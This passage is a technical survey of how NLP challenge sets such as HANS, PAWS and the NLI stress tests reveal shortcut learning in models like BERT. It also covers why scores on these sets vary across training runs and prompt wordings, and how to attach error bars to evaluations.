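*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) combines contrast sets with templates. Its 416 items in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, test whether a model can tell the use of a misogynistic insult from a quotation or condemnation of it. Simple classifiers reached at most 82% consistency, while a large language model got every item right. The paper treats this score as an optimistic ceiling and notes that the items are clean and templated.

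### What each design holds fixed

Each of these designs can create its own cues, because any feature that varies with the label can become one. The possible cues therefore depend on what a design keeps the same and what it changes.

| Design | What stays fixed | What changes | Possible new cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates (HANS) | A small vocabulary; complete word overlap | The sentence pattern | Each pattern has only one label |
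| Added distractor (AddSent) | The question, its answer and the original paragraph | One added sentence | The added sentence never has the right answer |
| Rearranged words (PAWS) | Nearly all the words | Word order and the method of generation | Traces of swapping suggest "not a paraphrase" |
| Edited items (contrast sets) | Most of a real test item | A few words, usually along with the label | The words experts choose for each label |

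The link between pattern and label in HANS does little to help a model not trained on HANS-like items, because the model hasn't learned which pattern goes with which label. The link becomes useful once researchers add such items to the training data. Similarly, Wang and Bansal explain that a model trained on AddSent's output can learn to avoid the stock fake answers and to ignore the last sentence, where the distractor always appears.

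Contrast sets give the best control over cues in the original text, since almost all of that text appears with both labels, but they don't control for cues in the edits. In one IMDb example, an expert made a negative review positive by calling its jokes "hilarious" and its premise "perfect". If experts often use the same words, a model can rely on those words without following the rest of the review. If most edits changed the label in the same direction, signs of editing would also be linked to one label. The UD English set avoids this by switching the phrase's attachment from a verb to a noun in 75 pairs and from a noun to a verb in the other 75.

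Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with PAWS, because swapping mostly produced non-paraphrases and back-translation mostly produced paraphrases. They reduced it by combining the two kinds of pair. Suppose sentence B is a swapped version of A with a different meaning, and C is a back-translation of A with the same meaning. B and C then form a non-paraphrase pair, so back-translated sentences appear with both labels. This doesn't help with the Quora part of PAWS, which has no back-translated pairs because the translation programs did badly on Quora questions. Swapped sentences may also remain slightly odd after people have corrected them, which would still give a model a clue to the label.

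A model can benefit from a new shortcut in a distractor set even when it hasn't trained on that set. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) built MEDQA-TD, a harder set of distractors for medical questions. A language model wrote several candidates for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that drew that same model most strongly toward a wrong answer. Nine other open models lost between 19 and 32 points.

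Hong and colleagues then tried to make four models more resistant to distractors by switching off selected attention heads, components that pass information between words. This raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the correct one. The models had started to avoid whichever option the added sentence suggested, which raises accuracy on any set where the distractor always points to a wrong answer. Blocking the models' access to the added sentence gave about 65% accuracy in both cases.

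## When does a lower score show that a model relies on a shortcut?

The argument that BERT relies on word overlap is an inference from effect to cause. A model that uses this shortcut will succeed where the shortcut gives the right answer and fail where it doesn't. BERT shows exactly this pattern, so it probably uses the shortcut.

HANS is designed so that a model using the shortcut would almost certainly get most of the non-entailed items wrong. It is less certain that BERT uses the shortcut, since something else could cause the same failures. The reverse inference is safer, because a model that gets most of these items right can't be answering by word overlap alone.

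### How much a result supports the shortcut

A result is strong evidence for a shortcut if other explanations make that result unlikely. Bayes' rule expresses this as odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | shortcut) / P(result | rival explanation)

Suppose we initially think it equally likely that a model uses a shortcut and that the new items are simply harder. A lower score on the challenge set has a probability of, say, 0.9 if the model uses the shortcut and 0.6 if the items are just harder, so seeing one moves the odds only from 1:1 to 1.5:1. We then learn that nearly all the errors are wrong answers of "entailment". If, given a lower score, this pattern has a probability of 0.9 under the shortcut explanation and 0.05 under the other, it multiplies the odds by 18, to 27:1. These numbers are invented, but they show why a specific pattern of errors can be much better evidence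 than a low score.

### Harder items, disputed labels and other shortcuts

PAWS, the set of sentence pairs with rearranged words, shows how difficulty can lower a score. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports that the longer sentence in each pair averages 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS, and that PAWS sentences have more complex grammar. BERT and RoBERTa became less accurate as PAWS sentences became longer and more complex.

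Tu and colleagues also trained models directly on HANS and PAWS, using about 12,000 items from each. All the models soon reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. HANS is easier to learn partly because its items come from only 30 templates. Still, if PAWS is hard even after training on thousands of its examples, a low PAWS score without that training can't be due entirely to a shortcut.

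A model may also lose points for a defensible answer. HANS labels "Probably the artists saw the authors" as not entailing "The artists saw the authors". Someone who takes "entailment" to mean "very likely true" might disagree, and a model trained on crowdworkers' loose judgments could learn the same standard. BERT matched the label on only 8% of items of this type. Such disputes can't explain its results on HANS as a whole, because the linguists who judged a sample agreed with 97% of the official labels.

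Finally, a model may use a different shortcut that leads to the same errors. HANS hypotheses such as "The lawyer danced" are short and use only words from the premise. In SNLI, entailed hypotheses tend to be short, so a model could learn to answer "entailment" for short hypotheses and fail on the same HANS items without comparing the two sentences. HANS can't separate these two shortcuts because it has no short hypotheses with little word overlap.

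### A low HANS score without a clear overlap shortcut

A model may also handle sentences badly only because they look so unlike its training data. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) give this explanation for the low HANS scores of a model they designed to avoid the overlap shortcut.

An ordinary classifier reads the two sentences and gives a probability for each label. A generative classifier instead asks how probable the text would be if each label were correct, and picks the label that makes the text most probable. Asael and colleagues divide an item into B, the part that might give away the label, and R, the rest. Bayes' rule then gives:

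p(label | B, R) = p(R | label, B) × p(label | B) / p(R | B)

The term p(label | B) is the probability of a label given only B, the suspect part. Asael and colleagues set it to one third for each label, so B alone can't favor any answer. For word overlap, B is the sentence pair with a mask over every word that doesn't occur in both sentences. The model learns to fill in the masked words for a given label.

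They built a generative classifier from BART, a pretrained model that generates text, and compared it with an ordinary classifier based on the same model. They tested both on MNLI development items and on a "hard" subset, the items that a classifier seeing only B got wrong. The ordinary classifier scored 86.4% on all the items and 79.7% on the hard ones. The generative classifier was much less accurate, at 63.7% and 65.6%, but did no worse on the hard items. Its answers also had almost no correlation with those of the classifier that saw only B (−0.04, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary classifier).

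On HANS, however, the generative classifier scored 50.7% on lexical overlap items, 57.7% on subsequence items and 53.2% on constituent items. Both of the other measures suggest that this model doesn't rely on an overlap shortcut, so a low HANS score may not be enough to show that a model does.

Asael and colleagues suggest that HANS is too different from the training data. MNLI sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens, with only one or two shared between the paired sentences, while HANS sentences are shorter and share nearly all their tokens. The model was therefore trained on inputs with many masks, but HANS inputs have almost none. This is a hypothesis, and the model's design suggests another reason. In "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", every word occurs in both sentences, so B is the whole item and nothing is left to fill in. With p(label | B) fixed at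 one third, the model in theory has no basis for choosing a label. It may fail on such items because the method treats the order of shared words as part of the bias.

### Why the two labels need separate scores

Very different behaviors can produce an average of about 50% on HANS. The table below compares three of them with people's answers and with the results of two models in *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022). The last column, calculated from the other scores, shows how often each would answer "entailment" on a set with equal numbers of both labels.

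| | Entailed items correct | Non-entailed items correct | Average | Answers of "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Never "entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| One of three labels at random | 33% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| BERT | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 85% |
| RoBERTa | 98.5% | 48.2% | 73.3% | 75% |
| Crowdworkers | 75% | 77% | 76% | 49% |

RoBERTa's average score is nearly as high as the crowdworkers'. But unlike the crowdworkers, RoBERTa made nearly all of its errors by wrongly answering "entailment".

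The average hides this difference for a simple mathematical reason. Let e be the share of entailed items that a model labels "entailment", and f the share of non-entailed items that it gives the same label. The model is right on a share e of the entailed items and 1 − f of the non-entailed ones, so:

average = (e + 1 − f) / 2 = 1/2 + (e − f) / 2

The average depends only on the difference between e and f. For BERT, e is 0.985 and f is 0.707, so the average is 0.639. A model that answered "entailment" much less often could get the same average if the difference were the same.

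BERT's scores also show that it didn't follow the overlap rule alone, which would have scored 100% on the entailed items and 0% on the non-entailed ones. BERT rejected 29.3% of the non-entailed items and only 1.5% of the entailed ones, so something in the sentences helped it tell them apart. It is more accurate to say that BERT relied heavily on overlap than that it relied on overlap alone.

Difficulty could still explain such one-sided errors if the non-entailed items were harder. Closely matched items help to rule this out. HANS has passive premises like "The senators were helped by the managers", with entailed hypotheses like "The managers helped the senators" and non-entailed ones like "The senators helped the managers". Both kinds of item have the same length, vocabulary and grammar. In the original experiment, BERT labeled every hypothesis of both kinds as entailed. If it had been guessing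 because passives were difficult, it would have rejected some of each.

Rajaee and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the full explanation is a model answering "entailment" by default when sentences look unfamiliar. They tested MNLI-trained models on SNLI, whose sentences people wrote, and grouped the items by word overlap. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, BERT was right on 99.7% of entailed items and 13.3% of non-entailed ones. When it contained at least 80% of the words but not all of them, the scores were 92.9% and 83.0%. The strong preference for "entailment" therefore doesn't depend on HANS's templates, and it largely disappears when even a few words of the hypothesis are missing from the premise.

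### Comparing labels within an ordinary test set

Serrano and colleagues use a similar comparison to look for shortcuts without building a new test set. They point out that accuracy on all the items containing a word such as "nobody" can't reveal a shortcut, because a model can maximise it by giving most of these items the usual label. They therefore split the items by whether they have the label that usually accompanies the word in training. A model that doesn't rely on the word should be equally accurate on both groups.

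A permutation test can check whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. Suppose a model gets all six items with the usual label right, but only one of four items with an unusual label. There are 120 ways to distribute seven correct answers among ten items, and only four of them put six correct answers in the first group. The probability of a difference this large by chance is therefore 4/120, or about 0.03.

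Serrano and colleagues applied the test to the 50 words most strongly associated with each label. For three RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, the probability was at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³. This rules out chance as the explanation, but not harder items or bad labels. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "favorite", which usually appears in neutral SNLI hypotheses because a photograph rarely shows what someone likes best. An item that contains "favorite" and has another label may be lower quality, and a model could get it wrong for that reason.

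### Removing the evidence against a shortcut

Changing the training data can test the cause more directly. If a model learned to trust word overlap because MNLI contains little evidence against it, removing that evidence should lower the model's score on HANS. The test items stay the same, so their difficulty, form and labels can't explain any drop in score.

Tu and colleagues removed minority examples, which are training items that contradict a shortcut supported by most of the data. They counted 727 non-entailed items in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because the two groups matched words differently. Tu and colleagues then ranked all the non-entailed items by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. As a control, they removed equal numbers of training items at random.

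Removing random training items left accuracy on HANS unchanged, but removing the high-overlap items lowered it for every model. After 6.4% of the training data was removed this way, most of the pretrained models did little better than chance. RoBERTa-large, which was the largest model and had the most pretraining text, lost slightly less accuracy than the others.

The random control shows that losing training data did not in itself cause the drop in accuracy. The control is imperfect because the targeted removal took only non-entailed items, which made "entailment" slightly more common in the remaining data. Removing 6.4% of the data this way would lower the share of non-entailed items from about 67% to 64%, which seems too small a change to push accuracy down to chance. Removing the same number of non-entailed items with low overlap would settle whether this change contributed to the drop.

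Tu and colleagues got a similar result for PAWS with far fewer items. They trained BERT on Quora Question Pairs and several other datasets, and it scored 45.9% on PAWS. When they removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with complete word overlap, less than 0.1% of the Quora training data, the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The model had evidently learned something from those overlapping pairs, though PAWS is also hard for other reasons.

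### What pretraining adds

The same work compared models with different amounts of pretraining. The scores are averages over five training runs, with MNLI as the training data for HANS and Quora Question Pairs for PAWS:

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS (Quora part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
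| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, pretraining raised BERT-base from chance to 62.5%, and larger models and more pretraining text brought further gains. But the removal experiment suggests that pretraining alone didn't teach the models enough about language to avoid the shortcut, since most pretrained models lost their advantage when the minority examples were removed. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from a few counterexamples, but doesn't let it handle a pattern for which it has seen none.

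The results for different parts of HANS fit this account. Of the 727 high-overlap items, 85% are of the lexical overlap type. BERT-base did best on that part of HANS, scoring 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on constituent items and 52.7% on subsequence items. On PAWS, pretraining brought no consistent gain. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the pairs, which they think require more counterexamples than the Quora data contains.

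They also trained for longer than usual. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, or passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. It was still learning the non-entailed training items with high overlap, which it took more than 15 epochs to fit almost perfectly. This fits the idea that HANS scores depend on minority examples, but longer training may not reliably help. When Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of three, BERT's HANS score rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, and RoBERTa's didn't improve.

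Rajaee and colleagues also question how much minority examples matter. They took a BERT model already trained on MNLI and trained it further on about 66,000 MNLI items that a simple model had failed to learn or had learned and then forgotten. This raised its accuracy on non-entailed HANS items from 29.3% to 55.9%, and leaving the high-overlap non-entailed items out of the extra training made little difference. But BERT had already seen the omitted items in its original training, so the result doesn't show that it could have improved without ever seeing them.

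### Training on data with weaker correlations

The opposite experiment weakens the spurious correlations and tests whether accuracy on the challenge set rises. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) did this by changing BERT's training data while keeping the model and training method the same.

They first trained GPT-2, a model that generates text, to write new NLI items. They then filtered the items with a statistic that measures how far a feature's labels depart from an even split:

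z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of items with the feature, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is one third. A word that appears in three items, always with "contradiction", has a z of about 2.4. The word "nobody" is far more frequent in SNLI and almost always comes with "contradiction", so its z is about 68. The statistic is therefore highest for features that are both frequent and strongly correlated with a label.

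Wu and colleagues calculated z for single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap, and the predictions of a model that saw only the hypothesis. They built the new dataset in batches. For each batch, they listed the features most strongly linked to each label in the data so far, and rejected any new item that had both a listed feature and the label linked to it. After training on SNLI, GPT-2 had learned the original correlations so well that this filter would have removed about 85% of the items it generated, so they trained it further to avoid such items.

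BERT-base scored 54.4% on HANS after training on the original MNLI. It scored 62.6% when Wu and colleagues added filtered items to MNLI, and 67.7% when they filtered MNLI as well. These gains suggest that correlations in the training data had lowered its score. They are weaker evidence about word overlap in particular than Tu and colleagues' experiment, because Wu and colleagues weakened many correlations at once and the new datasets were almost twice as large as MNLI.

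The size of the data doesn't seem to explain the whole gain. The two new datasets each have about 744,000 items, yet training on the more heavily filtered one gave a HANS score five points higher. That gap is only weak evidence, because scores varied by several points between training runs. The averages also don't show whether the gain on non-entailed items came with more errors on entailed ones, as it partly did when Min and colleagues added subject-object swaps to MNLI.

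### When changing the data gives a misleading answer

A model may still be using a shortcut even if changing the data has no effect. Serrano and colleagues gave each SNLI training item a weight, so that items in which a word has an unusual label counted for more. This made the labels more balanced for most of the words they tested. But when they trained new models on the weighted data and repeated their permutation test, the difference between usual and unusual labels was still significant (p ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴). One reason they suggest is that giving a few unusual examples more weight doesn't make them more varied, so the model still has little to generalise from.

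Adding data can also replace one shortcut with another. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus most of the HANS constructions, leaving out entailed passives such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". BERT then got every entailed passive wrong, although it had got them all right before. The added data contained many non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". A test with only non-entailed passives would have shown an improvement and missed these errors.

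One way to check for such replacement is to test the model on material unlike the added data. McCoy and colleagues used a set of short and long comparisons, which pairs sentences like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" with versions that swap the animals. These sentences use a different vocabulary from HANS and a construction that HANS lacks. Training on HANS-like items improved BERT's accuracy greatly on the short comparisons and slightly on the long ones, so BERT had learned more than the templates.

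### Which observations make the inference sound

Serrano and colleagues cite Tu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues as examples of work that treats lower performance on a new test set as a sign of bias. This criticism applies to a low score on its own. It applies less to a comparison of two training sets, because any hidden correlation in HANS is present in both tests and can't by itself explain a change in the score. The correlation could still matter if the new training data taught the model to use it, as happened with passives.

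The rival explanations call for different checks:

| Rival explanation | Useful check | Result for BERT on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| The items are harder | Human results for each label; closely matched items | People's errors were even, while BERT accepted both kinds of passive |
| The sentences look unfamiliar | Items of the same form where the shortcut works; ordinary sentences | BERT did well on entailed HANS items and showed the same bias on SNLI |
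| The labels are disputable | Judgments by people who did not write the items | Linguists agreed with 97% of the labels |
| The model uses another shortcut | A change to the training data that targets only the suspected one | Removing high-overlap counterexamples lowered HANS accuracy |

BERT's errors on HANS also go in the direction that the overlap shortcut predicts, so the evidence for that shortcut is strong. The last row is the weakest evidence, since removing items with high overlap may also have changed other features of the data. The evidence from PAWS is more mixed. Removing counterexamples lowered the score there too, but the pairs are hard to learn even with thousands of examples. The HANS averages alone don't show whether the generative classifier answered "entailment" too often, too rarely or almost at random.

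## How stable are scores on these sets?

A number called a random seed determines the random choices made in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. Retraining with a different seed barely changes a model's score on an ordinary test set, but it can change the score on parts of HANS by more than 60 percentage points.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

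On MNLI, the copies were almost interchangeable. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. They also agreed on HANS's entailed items, where every copy scored at least 93% in each of the three parts. The non-entailed items gave less consistent results (percentages of correct answers):

| Non-entailed HANS items | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
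|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Lexical overlap: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Lexical overlap: premise with a phrase like "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

In the original HANS experiment, BERT got every subject-object swap wrong. But among 100 copies of BERT trained on the same data, some rejected about two thirds of the swaps. BERT can therefore learn this distinction from MNLI, though not reliably. The evidence that BERT fails on passives and subsequence items is much stronger, because all 100 copies failed on them.

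McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of BERT's weights fit MNLI equally well, and that training reaches one of them by chance. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups, one that made some use of grammar on the lexical overlap items and one that treated sentences much like unordered collections of words. The two groups occupy separate "basins", regions of low training error separated by settings with higher error.

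This variation makes a single run weak evidence about a training set. Suppose researchers train one model on each of two datasets and compare the models' accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. If each score has a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(12² + 12²), or about 17 points, so a gain of 10 points could easily be luck. With 20 runs per dataset, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 4 points. Some published gains are too large for run-to-run variation to explain. When Min and colleagues added subject-object swaps to MNLI, accuracy on these items rose to 73%, well above the best score among the 100 ordinary copies.

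### Items that rise and fall together

A test with 30,000 items might be expected to give steadier scores than one with 10,000. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why HANS doesn't. They trained several models ten times each on SNLI and MNLI combined, and split the variance of each model's accuracy into two terms:

Var(accuracy) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/n²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

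Here n is the number of items, and Cᵢ is 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 otherwise. The first term is the variance that would remain if the results on different items were independent. It shrinks as a test grows, because it adds up n variances and divides by n². The second term, which covers pairs of items, is positive when the model tends to get items right or wrong together, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't make it disappear.

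The results for BERT-base are below, in percentage points. Each figure is a square root, so the two parts must be squared before they are added.

| Test set | Items | Standard deviation of accuracy | Independent part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9,842 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 (negative) |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SNLI, hard items | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
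| EQUATE, generated text | 8,318 | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |

The independent part accounts for a little over half of the variance on MNLI, but less than 1% on HANS. The HANS score varies more because its items vary together, not because single items are more erratic. The average variance of one item, calculated by multiplying the squared independent part by the number of items, is about 0.03 for both sets.

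An overall HANS score hides most of the instability, which is why the standard deviation of 1.51 may look small beside the range of 5% to 55% in the 100-copy study. The non-entailed lexical overlap items are only a sixth of HANS, so a standard deviation of 12 points on them adds only about 2 points to that of the overall score.

The covariance in HANS probably comes from its templates. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely BERT's answers to each pair of items changed together during training. When they arranged the items by template, those from the same template formed clear blocks of high correlation. MNLI had no such blocks. EQUATE, which tests reasoning about quantities, allows a comparison between natural and generated items. Its generated part has six times as many items as its natural part but a standard deviation five times as large.

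Zhou and colleagues also give an example of two HANS items with the largest covariance, 0.278. One pairs "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" with "The author encouraged the lawyer", and the other pairs "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" with "The senators supported the manager". This is the highest covariance possible with ten runs, and it means BERT got both items right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. The example is weaker evidence than the blocks, because HANS has about 450 million pairs of items and some would match perfectly by chance.

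Choosing the best version of a model doesn't remove the instability. Researchers usually keep the version that does best on ordinary development data, but Zhou and colleagues found that scores on many challenge sets correlated little with MNLI scores during training. They then used 80% of HANS to choose a version and tested it on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

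Ordinary test sets can also hide real differences between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with an unlimited supply of similar items. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation between its runs would remain however large the test was.

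### The effective number of items

The variance formula also shows how many independent items a correlated set is worth. If every item has variance v and every pair has correlation r, it becomes:

Var(accuracy) = (v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

A set of m independent items would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of items:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 items with an average correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10. It would still be about 10 for 10,000 items, because it cannot exceed 1/r. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers from a language model and recommends adding problems rather than samples.

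In HANS, the total variance is about 228 times the independent part (1.51² / 0.10², from the table of variances). The 30,000 items are therefore roughly equivalent to 130 independent ones for measuring how BERT varies between runs. An average correlation between items of less than 0.01 is enough to cause this, because there are so many pairs.

In a set made from templates, most of the correlation is within each template. Suppose that two items from the same template have a correlation of 0.5 and items from different templates have none:

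| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 60 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 545 |

Using ten times as many templates gives ten times as much information, but generating a hundred times as many items from the same templates adds almost none.

Recent tests have the same problem. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules, and they estimate that these are equivalent to about 130 independent questions. For a score near 74%, the standard error would be about 0.5 points with 6,690 independent questions, but nearly 4 points with 130. The three best models scored within one point of each other, and statistical tests that treated the rule as the unit of analysis couldn't distinguish them.

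### Error bars for models that only receive a prompt

Researchers now test most large language models by prompting them without fine-tuning. The weights stay fixed, so the training seed no longer matters to someone who only wants to measure this particular model. But the score still depends on which items the test contains, how the prompt is worded, and, if the model chooses its words partly at random, which answers it happens to give.

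Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If they come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, he recommends clustered standard errors. In slightly simplified form:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (sum of (score − mean score) in the cluster)² )

Suppose a test has ten templates with 100 items each, and a model gets every item right in seven templates and every item wrong in the other three. Its score is 70%. Treating the 1,000 items as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 73%. Clustering the errors by template gives a standard error of 14.5 points and an interval from 42% to 98%.

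Miller compared the two kinds of error on real results from Anthropic's models. The last column, calculated from his ratios, gives the effective number of questions:

| Test | What forms a cluster | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error / ordinary error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
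| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

For a set like HANS, it is natural to cluster examples by template. Clustered standard errors are less reliable when there are few clusters, and HANS has only 30. They also treat the templates as a random sample, but the HANS templates were chosen deliberately.

Repeated answers to one question form a cluster too. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in models' answers, has 225 scenarios, each run 30 times per model. The answers barely varied between runs, so counting all 6,750 runs per model as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repetition helps more when answers vary. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds.

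When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation from questions that are harder for both models. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this method halves the variance of the estimated difference. It also suits contrast sets, since each edited item can be compared with its original.

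Another approach is a mixed model, a regression that includes a separate term for each item or template. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) use one in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* to analyse 30,000 maths questions, made from 100 problems in 15 languages with 20 variants each. NIST, the US standards agency, also supports this approach. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses can confuse different kinds of performance, such as accuracy on one fixed test and accuracy on similar questions in general. In an evaluation of 22 models on three tests, NIST found that mixed models estimated this general accuracy correctly and measured its uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression.

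The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from several countries, gives broader advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends running several trials per item, calculating how many items the test needs, and reporting standard errors or intervals with every result. It also recommends diverse items, to reduce the effect of quirks that items share. But according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating clustered and paired errors, most published evaluations still report a score without an error bar.

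### Several wordings of the prompt

The wording of a prompt, like a training seed, can affect many items at once, so a larger test doesn't average out the effect. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 types of prompt on ten models that accept images as well as text. Small changes in wording and structure shifted accuracy by up to 15% for some models. They also point out that developers often report results from carefully chosen prompts, which makes comparisons between models unfair.

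The wording of a request can change models' ranking as well as their scores. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' outputs are, compares six wordings of the same request. The rank correlation between the models' scores under two wordings, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 under the original wording and between 5.27 and 7.97 under the other five.

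*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rewords the test questions up to five times and finds that the number of distinct answers a model gives to a question grows as wordings are added. Adding a wording can never lower this number, so the size of the increase matters more than its direction. The paper calls for evaluations that take variation in wording into account. Evaluators could do this by choosing several wordings before seeing any results, then reporting both the average score and the spread across wordings.

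Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tests seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and attributes much of the variation to rigid scoring methods, such as requiring an answer to match a fixed text. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less and the models' rankings agreed more closely across prompts. A low score on a challenge set could have the same cause, so researchers need to read a sample of the answers marked wrong before attributing them to a shortcut.

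## What correlations of their own have challenge sets been found to carry?

A challenge set's own correlations matter most once a model has trained on the set. Researchers found several of the clearest cases only after training models on part of a set and seeing scores rise suspiciously fast.

### Inoculation

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a challenge set is hard. A model may fail because its training data contained nothing like the new items, or because it can't learn what they require. Inoculation tests this by giving the model a small dose of the challenge set:

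1. Train the model on the original dataset and measure its accuracy on the original test items and on the challenge items. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue the training on a small number of challenge items, up to 1,000. Stop when accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five epochs.
3. Measure both accuracies again, using challenge items that the model has not trained on.

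Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes, though real results can fall between them:

| Original test score | Challenge score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to nearly the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model has a weakness that a few examples don't fix |
| Falls | May or may not rise | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because of different label frequencies or an artifact in one of them |

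They applied the method to five of the six NLI "stress tests" and to Adversarial SQuAD, the reading-comprehension set with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

### The stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, sampled 100 MNLI items that a strong model got wrong, and attributed 29 of the errors to word overlap and 13 to negation words such as "not". They then wrote programs to generate large numbers of items for six of these weaknesses. The table gives an example of each test, with the numerical one shortened. The examples for word overlap, negation and length mismatch all alter the same MNLI pair, which has the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent." The last column gives the range of scores for six models, which scored between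 64% and 74% on ordinary MNLI items.

| Test | Premise | Hypothesis | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | I love the Cinderella story. | I hate the Cinderella story. | 6–36% |
| Numerical reasoning | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. | 21–31% |
| Word overlap | (unchanged) | (with "and true is true" added) | 47–58% |
| Negation | (unchanged) | (with "and false is not true" added) | 40–52% |
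| Length mismatch | (with "and true is true" added five times) | (unchanged) | 48–64% |
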